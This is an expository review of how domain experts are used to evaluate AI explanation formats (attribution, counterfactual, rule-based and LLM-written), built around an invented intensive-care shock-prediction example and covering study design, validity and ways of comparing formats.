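# Evaluating AI Explanations with Domain Experts: Scenario Studies, Satisfaction Questionnaires and Their Validity

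## What an expert evaluation of AI explanations is

An expert evaluation of AI explanations is a study in which domain experts, such as doctors, engineers or meteorologists, judge explanations of an AI system's outputs. Researchers prepare realistic situations, called scenarios or cases, each with its input data and the AI model's output. Every expert sees the same cases, reads one or more explanations of each output and usually rates them on a questionnaire. Developers run such studies to learn whether an explanation is useful to the people who will work with it, and often to choose between different formats for explaining the same output.

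The studies belong to the research field of explainable AI (XAI). Many models that learn from data take so many numerical steps to produce an output that nobody, including their developers, can tell the reasons for it by looking at the computation.

### Why an output may need explaining

Many AI outputs need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave two examples: ad servers, because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have studied it well enough to trust it. They argued that explanations are needed when designers could not specify everything they wanted from the system. In their medical example, developers optimise a system for cholesterol control but leave out how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. Such a system can meet its target and still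 give poor advice, and an explanation might reveal the omission where the output alone does not. They distinguished this "incompleteness" from uncertainty, which a system can report as a probability.

In an invented example, an intensive-care unit uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of going into shock within 12 hours and sounds an alarm at 50 per cent. The model puts a 67-year-old woman's risk at 78 per cent. Her blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 3.4 millimoles per litre. Her mean blood pressure is low, at 62 millimetres of mercury, and she is breathing fast. The doctor on duty already has these measurements but cannot tell how the model got from them to 78 per cent. The developer could offer any of the following.

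| Format | What the doctor reads (invented) |
|---|---|
| A, attribution | Average risk in the unit 20%. Lactate +27, blood pressure +18, breathing rate +9, urine output +6, temperature −2. Risk for this patient 78%. |
| B, counterfactual | With lactate at 1.9 and blood pressure at 70, the risk would have been 41% and there would have been no alarm. |
| C, rule-based | Lactate above 3.0 and blood pressure below 65: alarm. The model sounds the alarm for 96% of patients who meet both conditions; 8% of patients meet both. |

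An attribution explanation gives each input a score for how much it changed the output. In the table, the unit's average plus the scores equals the patient's risk. A common way to compute the scores uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, was also the most used in the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025).

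A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the input would have changed the output. An algorithm searches for an altered version of the patient's data that falls on the other side of the alarm threshold, often one that changes as few inputs as possible. The number of changes is easy to compute, but Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) point out in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that counterfactuals with the fewest changes often suggest nothing a person can act on. For example, a doctor can raise blood pressure with drugs but cannot directly adjust lactate.

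A rule-based explanation states conditions on the input that are sufficient for the output, or nearly so. The usual method is called Anchors, and two numbers describe each rule *r* that it produces. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the patient and *z* for another set of patient data drawn at random from a distribution that the researchers choose. Then, in the definitions that *MAnchors* (2025) sets out:

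precision(*r*) = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *r*

coverage(*r*) = probability that *z* satisfies *r*

Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision meets a set threshold. Because it estimates precision from samples, it can guarantee that the threshold is met only with high probability. An earlier version, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), selected the shortest rule that was precise enough. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives a restaurant review example in which the presence of four words keeps the model's prediction positive with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. An attribution method would instead give every word in the review a weight.

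The formats help answer different questions, and readers do not always notice. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine laypeople about a model that scored credit applications. They asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that value rose, and what the applicant could change to get a better score. An attribution supports answers to only the first two questions, and a counterfactual supports an answer to only the last. Participants also answered questions that the explanation they saw could not support. Four of the nine took an attribution score to show which way to move the input, and seven assumed that the inputs named in a counterfactual were the most important ones. A doctor could make the same mistakes with the shock patient, for example by taking "+27" beside lactate to mean that a normal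 lactate would take 27 points off the risk. None of the three formats shows that lowering the lactate would help the patient, because they all describe the model, not the disease.

### What a study can measure

A "good" explanation can mean many things. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, which together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Many of the terms overlapped or were synonyms. Speith advised paying attention to what is being measured, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly record in the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*. Understanding an explanation is different from understanding an output or a model, so readers can't tell what a study measured if it reports only "understanding". There are so many properties partly because several disciplines are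 involved. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes machine-learning researchers relying on numerical analysis while researchers in human-computer interaction test people.

Six objects matter for the shock model. The last column of the table below shows how many of the 82 studies in the healthcare review measured the closest property on that review's list.

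| Object | Question in the shock case | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation describe what the model actually computed? | 1 |
| Plausibility | Does it agree with what the doctor already believes about the patient? | 25 |
| Understanding of the explanation | Does the doctor read the chart, example or rule correctly? | 18 |
| Understanding of the model | Can the doctor predict the output for another patient? | 24 |
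| Satisfaction | Does the doctor feel that they understand? | 11 |
| Effect on decisions | Does the doctor decide better with the explanation than without it? | 23 |

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only one study of faithfulness partly because they looked only at studies with users, and faithfulness can be measured without users. Still, the gap between 1 and 25 makes it easy to mistake an expert's approval for evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

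Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human judgement therefore measures plausibility. Suppose the shock model relied on how often nurses had ordered blood tests, a sign that the staff were already worried, but chart A attributed its predictions to lactate. Doctors would probably like the chart, because lactate is what they would have looked at themselves. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly will look wrong to an expert, who may then mark the explanation down for the model's fault.

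Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answer. To test faithfulness, the developer has to intervene on the model, for example by replacing the patient's lactate with a typical value and running the model again. If the risk barely moves, the "+27" is suspect.

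Measuring understanding requires a test with right and wrong answers. In a second study, Xuan and colleagues gave 316 laypeople questions about explanations, with "cannot tell from this explanation" among the options. Participants who saw only an attribution chart and a short note on what it communicates got 67.6 per cent right when the chart held the answer. When it did not, they recognised this only 28.7 per cent of the time. If the questions had covered only what was on the chart, it would have seemed well understood. Specialists may do better than laypeople, but a doctor's feeling of having understood still needs to be checked. Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding. Satisfaction questionnaires measure perceived understanding, and their ratings can differ from what people go on to do.

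### Between computed scores and trials in real work

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still uses their scheme. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer scores explanations on some formal property, such as the number of inputs a counterfactual changes, without involving people. This takes few resources, is repeatable, and is well suited to measuring faithfulness, but a good score doesn't show whether anyone can use the explanation.

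Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output. Researchers can recruit hundreds of participants online and control the conditions closely. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) found that studies often use people from online panels as stand-ins for the intended users. It describes many studies of new explanation concepts as methodologically sound but remote from real applications, because their tasks were fictional and simplified.

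In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners do their job with the help of an explanation, and researchers measure the result. Participants at Dagstuhl sketched a plan for such a study in intensive care. Nurses would decide which of ten patients gets the one free bed, first without the model and then with its ranking. One group would see only the ranking, a second would also see counterfactuals, and a third would see the ranking with attributions. The model would be right in 80 per cent of the decisions, so researchers could see whether nurses followed it when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

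Expert scenario studies fall between lay experiments and trials in real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted studies where experts do "a simpler or partial task" as application-grounded, and a panel that diagnoses prepared cases fits that description. A panel that only rates explanations fits it less well. Its members are experts and its material is realistic, but rating explanations is closer to the lay task of picking the better one, which Doshi-Velez and Kim described as a quantitative version of a basic face-validity test (a check that something looks right).

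The distinction is less clear in practice. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), a paper on explaining automatic controllers for greenhouses, buildings and industrial plants, had seven experts rate explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, trust and usefulness, and it cites Doshi-Velez and Kim for the protocol. The accuracy rating was meant to measure technical correctness, and the experts could compare each explanation with plots of the controller's behaviour, so they did not have to rely on intuition alone. But the panel consisted of four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists, who are unlikely to have been equally able to judge technical correctness.

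### What experts add and what they cost

A doctor has medical knowledge that a layperson playing the role lacks. The Dagstuhl group wanted nurses for the triage study because understanding the explanations properly takes a medical background, and it doubted that online recruits could play a hiring manager. An intensive-care doctor may notice that a rule would apply to half the patients just out of surgery, or that a counterfactual requires a blood pressure no patient could reach in time.

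However, experts who know the patients may not know the model, so their judgments about the case deserve more weight than their judgments about the model. Of the 116 groups of participants in the healthcare review, only nine had knowledge of both the medical field and AI, and for most groups the studies did not report any AI knowledge. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, add that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design.

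Experts are also scarce and expensive. Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent, tested an explanation method with people. The true share is probably higher, because their search caught only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such testing in particular words. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences and found that one in five tested them with people. Many of the studies Suh and colleagues found used college students, and several had only two or three domain experts. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for examining weather-related predictions, relied on three specialists because the tool is so specialised, and offers their interviews as initial feedback.

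One proposed way around the shortage is to use AI models as participants. Kenny and colleagues tried 14 models on adaptations of five earlier human studies, one of which had compared three explanation dashboards with 70 healthcare professionals. In the adaptation of that study, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the professionals' ranking, but the agreement was clearly better than none for only five. The researchers present the method as a complement to testing with people.

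### Twelve doctors, six cases, three formats

Suppose the developer of the invented shock model recruits twelve intensive-care doctors and prepares six patient cases. Each case comes with the model's output and all three formats: the attribution chart (A), the counterfactual (B) and the rule (C). Every doctor rates every format on every case, which makes 18 ratings per doctor and 216 in all. Researchers call this a within-person design because each participant rates all the formats. The developer will use the results to decide which format to build into the product.

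A panel of twelve would not be unusual, since 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review had 16 participants or fewer. Attribution appeared in 58 of the review's 82 studies, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Only four studies explicitly compared explanation methods, so the developer has little earlier work to draw on.

Before any doctor sees a case, the developer should check that all three formats are faithful to the model. The Dagstuhl report puts technical soundness ahead of user studies, and asking doctors to choose between formats wastes their time if one of them misdescribes the model. Even among faithful formats, there may be no single best one. In *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp and Sadeghi, 2025), 17 people compared two kinds of explanation for the behaviour of smart environments. They preferred plain causal explanations when time was short and counterfactuals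 when they wanted to fix a problem. Both situations arise in intensive care, so the result could depend heavily on which six cases the developer chooses.

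## Building the cases and the explanation formats

### Where the cases come from

The developer of the shock model can take its six cases from real records or write them. Real records include the complications of practice, such as missing tests and patients with several illnesses. If the developer draws the records at random from a defined group of patients, the results apply to that group. The patients should come from outside the model's training data, because a model usually does better on that data than it will in use. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used 50 real patients from the test data of a model that predicts whether someone with COVID-19 needs a hospital bed. Ten clinicians from the hospital that had treated those patients each worked through ten cases.

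Invented cases give more control than real records because the developer can change one value, such as lactate, and leave the rest alone. The output and explanations still have to come from running the model on the invented data, and a combination of values that no real patient has may produce an erratic output. Slightly altering a real record and rerunning the model gives much of the same control with less of that risk.

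Collections of teaching cases are convenient because experts have already vetted them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. But editors value such cases for what they teach, so results may not carry over to an ordinary shift.

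Wherever the cases come from, the developer should choose them before looking at the explanations, to avoid favouring patients whose explanations look neat. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists the case of one real patient whose condition a model predicted would worsen, and explained the prediction with an attribution chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule. Two senior cardiologists had already checked the case and the explanations for clinical plausibility. This check spares participants nonsensical explanations, but it can also filter out ones that look wrong to a doctor, which the finished product will sometimes produce. The researchers acknowledge that, with a single case, they can't tell whether the specialists would have had the same preferences for a different patient.

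The difficulty of the cases also matters, because an explanation adds little when the doctor already knows the answer, and doctors may not agree on the right answer to a very hard case. Spitzer's team had three radiologists rate candidate cases from 1 (easy) to 5 and dropped those that seemed too easy or too hard, though eight of the final 20 were still rated 1. The team also split the cases by how well radiologists had done on them without AI help, which is a better measure of difficulty because it doesn't rely on guesses.

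### Outputs the model got right and wrong

Many studies of AI advice aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If all the advice in a study is correct, over-reliance cannot occur, and a doctor who accepts everything gets a perfect score. An explanation format that only makes the model more convincing will then appear to improve the doctors' judgement.

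*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that included both kinds of output. Adding written explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Taking those figures at face value, if a share *p* of the cases has right outputs, the change in appropriate responses, in percentage points, is

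change = 4.7*p* − 2.3(1 − *p*)

When all the outputs are right, the explanations add 4.7 points. When half are wrong, they add 1.2, and when fewer than about one in three are right, they do harm. The developer chooses *p*, so it should report results for right and wrong outputs separately. A pooled figure would predict results in the hospital only if the model were wrong there as often as in the study.

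Bergomi and colleagues gave each clinician five right outputs and five wrong ones, and told them that some were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the outputs on average, so they must have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones. The researchers saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. This may explain the high agreement, but the wrong cases also seemed harder, and many were probably borderline, where agreeing with a wrong output is a smaller mistake. The right outputs always came first, to avoid putting the clinicians off, and this may have built trust that carried into the second half. The clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so their agreement can't be attributed to any one format.

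Studies also need to define "wrong" when the output is a probability. If the shock model is well calibrated, 22 of every 100 patients given a 78 per cent risk will not go into shock, and a doctor could not have identified them from any explanation. A wrong output is a useful test only if the case contains a reason for a careful doctor to doubt it, such as a faulty measurement or a harmless cause of high lactate.

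### Making the formats comparable

A fair comparison of explanation formats explains the same output from the same model. One of the three explanations in Bergomi's study came from a Bayesian network, which is readable by design, while the other two explained a separate black-box model. The network got the lowest ratings, but the clinicians may have been reacting to the different model as much as to the different format. In *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023) compared a small decision tree with a larger one and concluded that the longer explanation was preferable. The small tree classified 92.7 per cent of wines correctly and the larger one 97.8 per cent, so the trees differed in accuracy as well as in the length of their explanations.

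Formats can also explain different things about the same model. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patients and gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a chart showing which inputs matter across all patients. Counterfactuals for the individual patient got 4.2, and one kind of individual attribution got 3.1. The top-rated chart would have looked the same for every patient. The mismatch was subtler in the heart study, where the rule explained why the risk fell between 67 and 100 per cent, while the chart explained the exact figure. Four clinicians complained about the wide band. In the shock study, format A explains the 78 per cent, while B and C explain the alarm. The developer should at least print "78%, alarm" above all three.

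The amount of information is harder to equalise. The heart model used seven laboratory values, but its rule included only two. Of the 15 specialists, ten found the rule too simple, ten ranked it last and twelve ranked the chart first. Haas and colleagues note that the formats differed in how much detail they gave. The result could equally reflect a dislike of rules or a dislike of short explanations.

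A developer could separate the two by also testing a shorter chart. Suppose a chart listing seven inputs gets an average rating of 4.2 and a rule naming three gets 3.3 (all figures are invented). A version of the chart that shows the three largest scores and combines the other four in a single bar gets 3.5. Shortening the chart then accounts for 0.7 of the original 0.9 gap, and the remaining 0.2 is the difference between a chart and a rule of about the same size. Without the short chart, the developer would have attributed the whole 0.9 to the format.

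Lengthening the rule instead would not work as well. Each added condition lowers the rule's coverage or leaves it unchanged, and a rule with seven conditions might describe almost nobody but the patient in question. Rules are also useful partly because they are short. The developer therefore has to decide whether to compare the formats as it would ship them or with information held equal. The two comparisons can give different results, and either is legitimate if the developer reports which one it made.

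Explanation formats also differ in visual polish. The heart specialists saw a coloured diagram, a table of numbers and a line of text, and praised the diagram's bars and colours. One way to control for this is to treat content and presentation (chart or text) as separate variables, as *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) does. Another is to present everything in the same medium. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used templates to turn both attributions and counterfactuals into sentences. Medical users still gave the attributions the best overall ratings, so attractive bars cannot be the reason for that preference.

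Training deserves the same care. Doctors have read bar charts since school, but few have seen a counterfactual. Six of the heart specialists at first mistook the rows of the counterfactual table for measurements over time, and seven were unsure what the scores in the chart meant. Bergomi's team trained its clinicians with a video and later wondered whether poor instruction had contributed to the Bayesian network's low ratings. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral recommend instructions, a worked example and then a comprehension test; in one of their studies, 38 of 47 students passed and went on. With only twelve doctors, the developer needs to keep them all, including any who fail such a test. Equal training time alone would favour the familiar format, so the developer would do better to give every format the same number of minutes, test the doctors on each, and correct misreadings before the ratings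 begin.

### What to compare the formats with

Ratings of three formats show which one doctors prefer, but even that format may be no better than no explanation. Testing this requires a baseline, and the simplest is the output alone, such as "78%, alarm". Comparing the decisions doctors make with only the output to those they make with a full explanation shows what the explanation adds. This baseline is less useful for measuring satisfaction, since doctors cannot sensibly rate an explanation they were not given.

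A placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no information, fills that gap. An invented example for the shock patient is "The risk is 78 per cent because the model's analysis of this patient's data produced a high value." If doctors rate this nearly as highly as the attribution chart, much of the chart's rating reflects the presence of a reason rather than its content. Comparing ratings of the placebic sentence with ratings of the output alone measures the effect of having something to read, and comparing the chart with the placebic sentence measures the effect of the content. These comparisons require a placebic version about as long and polished as the real explanation.

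Spitzer and colleagues used two baseline groups of radiologists, one with no AI and one that saw the AI's diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning. Compared with no AI, the bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, which could have been chance, and the step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. The 7.2-point difference seems to come from the reasoning.

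Asking GPT-4, the large language model (LLM) used as the AI, for a different kind of explanation also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a bare answer. The reasoning was also longer, averaging 189 words against 63. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where help might have mattered most. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw the bare diagnosis (25 to 31 per cent). Those who saw the list of five did so most often, at 63 to 80 per cent. Without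 the bare-diagnosis group, the reasoning would have seemed to protect radiologists from bad advice, because the list made them more likely to follow it.

### Paragraphs written by a language model

GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnoses, but a developer can also ask an LLM to explain the output of a separate model, such as the one that predicts shock. The explanation is easy to read, and the developer can adjust its length, tone and vocabulary. Its faithfulness depends largely on the information the LLM is given. *EvalxNLP* (2025), which presents a tool for testing explanation methods, has the LLM put attribution scores into words rather than give its own reasons, because those might have nothing to do with the model.

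Even then, the text can depart from what the model computed. Given the scores for the shock patient, an LLM might write, "Her raised lactate and low blood pressure suggest early septic shock from an untreated infection" (invented). The lactate and blood pressure come from the chart, but the LLM added the infection from its general medical knowledge, and the shock model computed nothing about it. A doctor would probably find the sentence more helpful because it mentions the infection.

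How often this happens varies. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) reports a check of 100 LLM explanations for a model predicting return visits to emergency departments. Ninety-nine completely matched the attribution scores and the patients' records, and the other gave a number as 92 instead of 93. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), paragraphs from a single LLM agreed only modestly with the attributions. A pipeline that added clinical guidelines produced text that was easier to use at the bedside but agreed with the attributions even less. The comparison rests on few cases, but it suggests that developers who polish the text for readability can make it less faithful without noticing. Text that matches the attributions perfectly may still misdescribe the model, because the attributions themselves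 may be wrong.

Fluent wording itself affects how people respond to an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding LLM text to explanation charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutrally worded explanation than with no explanation, but the effect seemed to fade when the wording became extremely persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. The developer therefore has to fix tone and length before the study, as part of the format.

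In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts compare text written by an LLM directly with charts. Their model estimates young people's risk of psychosis from summaries of clinical interviews. In a ten-minute questionnaire, 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven explanation formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Mean rating |
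|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentence from the summary | 4.25 |
| One LLM narrative | 4.08 |
| Several LLM narratives | 4.21 |
| Symptom chart with one LLM narrative | 4.32 |

The last four formats were all rated clearly higher than the two word-based ones, but did not differ significantly from one another. The experts therefore showed no significant preference for a freshly written narrative over a single sentence selected by its attribution score. Grouping the scores by symptom instead of by word raised the bar chart's rating by 1.5 points without adding any prose, which suggests that much of the problem with the original chart was that it showed scores for individual words.

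The narratives also gave the surrounding context and a quotation from the young person, which the charts did not. An automated check found that 6.76 per cent of the narratives' statements contradicted the source text, and a statement that agrees with the interview may still misdescribe the model's computation. The questionnaire's introduction described the system as more than 90 per cent accurate and called this "very exciting", which may have raised all the ratings. Fong and colleagues asked how interpretable the formats were but did not test whether any of them would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction.

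A developer who wants to add an explanatory paragraph to the shock study should restrict the LLM to the inputs and values in the chart and check every sentence against them. The developer should also save the text in advance, because the LLM's wording can change each time and all twelve doctors need to read the same words.

### Do written cases predict what professionals do?

Health researchers have for decades used vignettes, short written cases that clinicians work through as if the patient were real. They often check vignettes against standardised patients, trained actors who present the same complaint to every clinician. *Vignette Research Methodology* recounts the best-known comparison, by Peabody and colleagues, in which vignettes came closer than medical records to the quality of care that the actors observed in an outpatient clinic. Doing better than medical records is a modest standard,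 since doctors do much that they never write down. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* pointed out in 2015 that nobody had yet validated vignettes for complex emergency care, which is closer to intensive care than a clinic visit is.

Some of the support comes from users of a commercial vignette tool owned by QURE Healthcare. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* describes the tool as correlating well with actual practice. *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions* also calls it validated, and several of the trial's researchers were affiliated with the company.

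*The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* reports a less encouraging result from seven Chinese provinces. Actors posing as patients visited primary-care clinicians unannounced, and the same clinicians later worked through a matching case on a computer. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when the two scores are identical for everyone and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. The coefficient also falls if everyone does better on the computer, even if their ranking stays the same, so low values do not prove that the computer cases ranked clinicians wrongly. The researchers could match only 146 computer scores to the 720 visits. Still, the computer cases were no better than guessing for predicting which tests a clinician would order.

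Critics of vignettes usually object that they lack time pressure and consequences. A doctor reading about the shock patient at a desk has no other alarms to answer and cannot harm anyone. Defenders reply that vignettes allow standardisation. *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India* argues that providers' scores are comparable because they all face the same mix of cases rather than different patients.

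The reply is strong for comparing explanation formats, because if working at a desk makes all three look better by the same amount, their order stays the same. But time pressure is unlikely to affect them equally. A doctor who likes a 150-word paragraph at a desk may never finish it during a night shift, while a short rule would still be quick to read. The developer can reduce this problem by setting a realistic time limit for each case. The validation studies also compared what clinicians did on paper with what they did in practice, so they provide little evidence about whether a doctor who rates a chart highly will use it.

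### Six cases for the shock model

The developer in the running example draws real records of patients whose outcome is known, sorts them by whether the model was right, and asks three intensive-care doctors outside the panel to rate the difficulty of each case without seeing the model's output. It then picks three pairs of equally difficult cases, each with one right and one wrong output of the same kind. This avoids the problem in Bergomi's study, where the wrong outputs tended to be on the hard cases. All details of the running example are invented.

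| Case | Patient | Model's output | What happened | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 67, lactate 3.4, low blood pressure | 78%, alarm | Shock after 5 hours | Easy |
| 2 | Man, 45, lactate 4.1 soon after a seizure | 64%, alarm | No shock; lactate soon normal | Easy |
| 3 | Man, 58, slight fever the day after bowel surgery | 55%, alarm | Shock after 9 hours | Hard |
| 4 | Woman, 72, liver disease, blood pressure always low | 61%, alarm | No shock | Hard |
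| 5 | Man, 39, recovering from planned surgery | 9%, no alarm | No shock | Medium |
| 6 | Woman, 81, urinary infection, last lactate six hours old | 31%, no alarm | Shock after 4 hours | Medium |

Each case with a wrong output contains a clue that a doctor could use to spot the error. In case 2 the clue is a seizure, which raises lactate for a while without any danger of shock. An explanation that points to lactate may prompt the doctor to remember this. In case 6 the clue is the age of the blood test. The doctors know that some outputs are wrong but not how many, and the right and wrong cases are mixed.

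For every case, the developer prints the output and the full table of measurements, with normal ranges, beside each format. The developer also shortens the attribution charts. The chart for case 1 keeps the scores for lactate and blood pressure and combines the other three inputs into a single score of +13, so it names two inputs, as the counterfactual and the rule do.

Every doctor sees all three formats for each patient, so a decision made at the end couldn't be attributed to any one format. The developer therefore asks each doctor to decide (treat now, watch closely or carry on as before) after seeing the first format and before seeing the other two. Twelve doctors and six cases give 72 decisions. If each format comes first equally often on each case, there are 24 decisions per format, 12 of them on cases where the output was wrong.

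## Asking experts to compare formats

After finishing case 1, a doctor on the invented panel has read the attribution chart (A), the counterfactual (B) and the rule (C) for the same patient. The developer can ask her to compare them in several ways, and the table shows how one doctor might respond to each.

| Task | Her answer (invented) | What the answer does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each format from −2 to +2 | A +1, B 0, C 0 | Whether she would take B or C if she could not have A |
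| Rank all three | A, B, C | How far apart they are, or whether any is good |
| Choose within each pair | A over B, A over C, C over B | Whether either format in a pair is good |
| Choose one to keep | A | Whether B or C came close |
| Think aloud while reading | "Lactate, fine. But 27 of what?" | How many other doctors had the same problem |

### Rating, ranking and choosing

Of the first four tasks, only rating shows whether a format is any good, because the scale has a neutral point. But doctors may use the scale differently: one may give +2 to any format she can work with, while another reserves it for exceptional ones. This matters less when every doctor rates every format, since the developer can then compare the ratings that each doctor gave to different formats. Ratings also allow ties, so if the panel likes every format, the ratings give the developer little help in choosing.

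Ranking makes experts choose between formats but doesn't record how much they prefer one to another. In the study by Haas and colleagues, the 15 heart specialists gave the attribution chart a mean rank of 1.26, the counterfactuals 2.20 and the rule 2.53. In the interviews, however, 11 of the 15 said something positive about how useful the rule was and only two said something negative, compared with ten and four for the chart. Most of the specialists seem to have seen some use for the rule while preferring the other formats.

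*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, 18 of which explicitly asked clinicians to compare or rank explanation methods. In one study, ten radiologists rated all the methods poorly for prostate scans, but a ranking would still have placed one method first.

One remedy is to include "no explanation" among the options. Trapp and Sadeghi did this in their smart-environment study, where participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation in each of six scenes. If someone ranks a format below "no explanation", the developer knows that this person would rather have no explanation than one in that format.

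Choosing within pairs is easier than ranking a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Three formats make three pairs per case, and seven make 21. Developers can turn the choices into scores with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites. It gives each format a strength *s*, such that

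probability of choosing A over B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose the twelve doctors choose A over B in 48 of their 72 comparisons. From this pair alone, A's estimated strength is twice B's. Doubling every strength would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores are only relative and cannot show that all the formats are poor. They can also exaggerate a preference. If every doctor finds A slightly better in every comparison, A wins all 72, and its estimated strength relative to B is infinite.

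Pairs can reveal indecision, which is an advantage over a ranking. The doctor in the table ranked B above C but chose C over B when she saw only those two. She probably has no preference between them.

Asking each doctor to choose one format to keep most closely matches the developer's decision. But if seven choose A and five choose B, the developer doesn't know whether the five would be content with A or would switch it off. The question also assumes the product can show only one format. "None" and "more than one" are easy to add as answers.

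Experts' comments can show a developer what to fix, while a low rating shows only that something is wrong. One cardiologist in Haas's study, for example, said that a sodium level of 155 in a counterfactual "would be incompatible with life". Haas and colleagues also describe an earlier study of treatment advice for sepsis, in which clinicians thought aloud as they considered recommendations. The clinicians usually weighed parts of a recommendation against their own judgement rather than accepting or rejecting it outright, and they found comparisons with alternative treatments especially persuasive.

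Experts' spoken comments take work to analyze. Two researchers on Haas's team independently sorted the statements from eight interviews into categories, checked that they agreed, and then divided the other seven interviews between them. Counts of comments are still hard to interpret, because a doctor who doesn't mention a problem may have missed it or thought it too minor to bring up. Talking can also change how carefully people read, so it is safer to collect comments on a case whose ratings the developer won't use.

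### Judging formats together or apart

People can reverse their preference depending on whether they see two options side by side (joint evaluation) or only one of them (separate evaluation). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, students decided what salary to offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written ten programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the other. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the more experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades.

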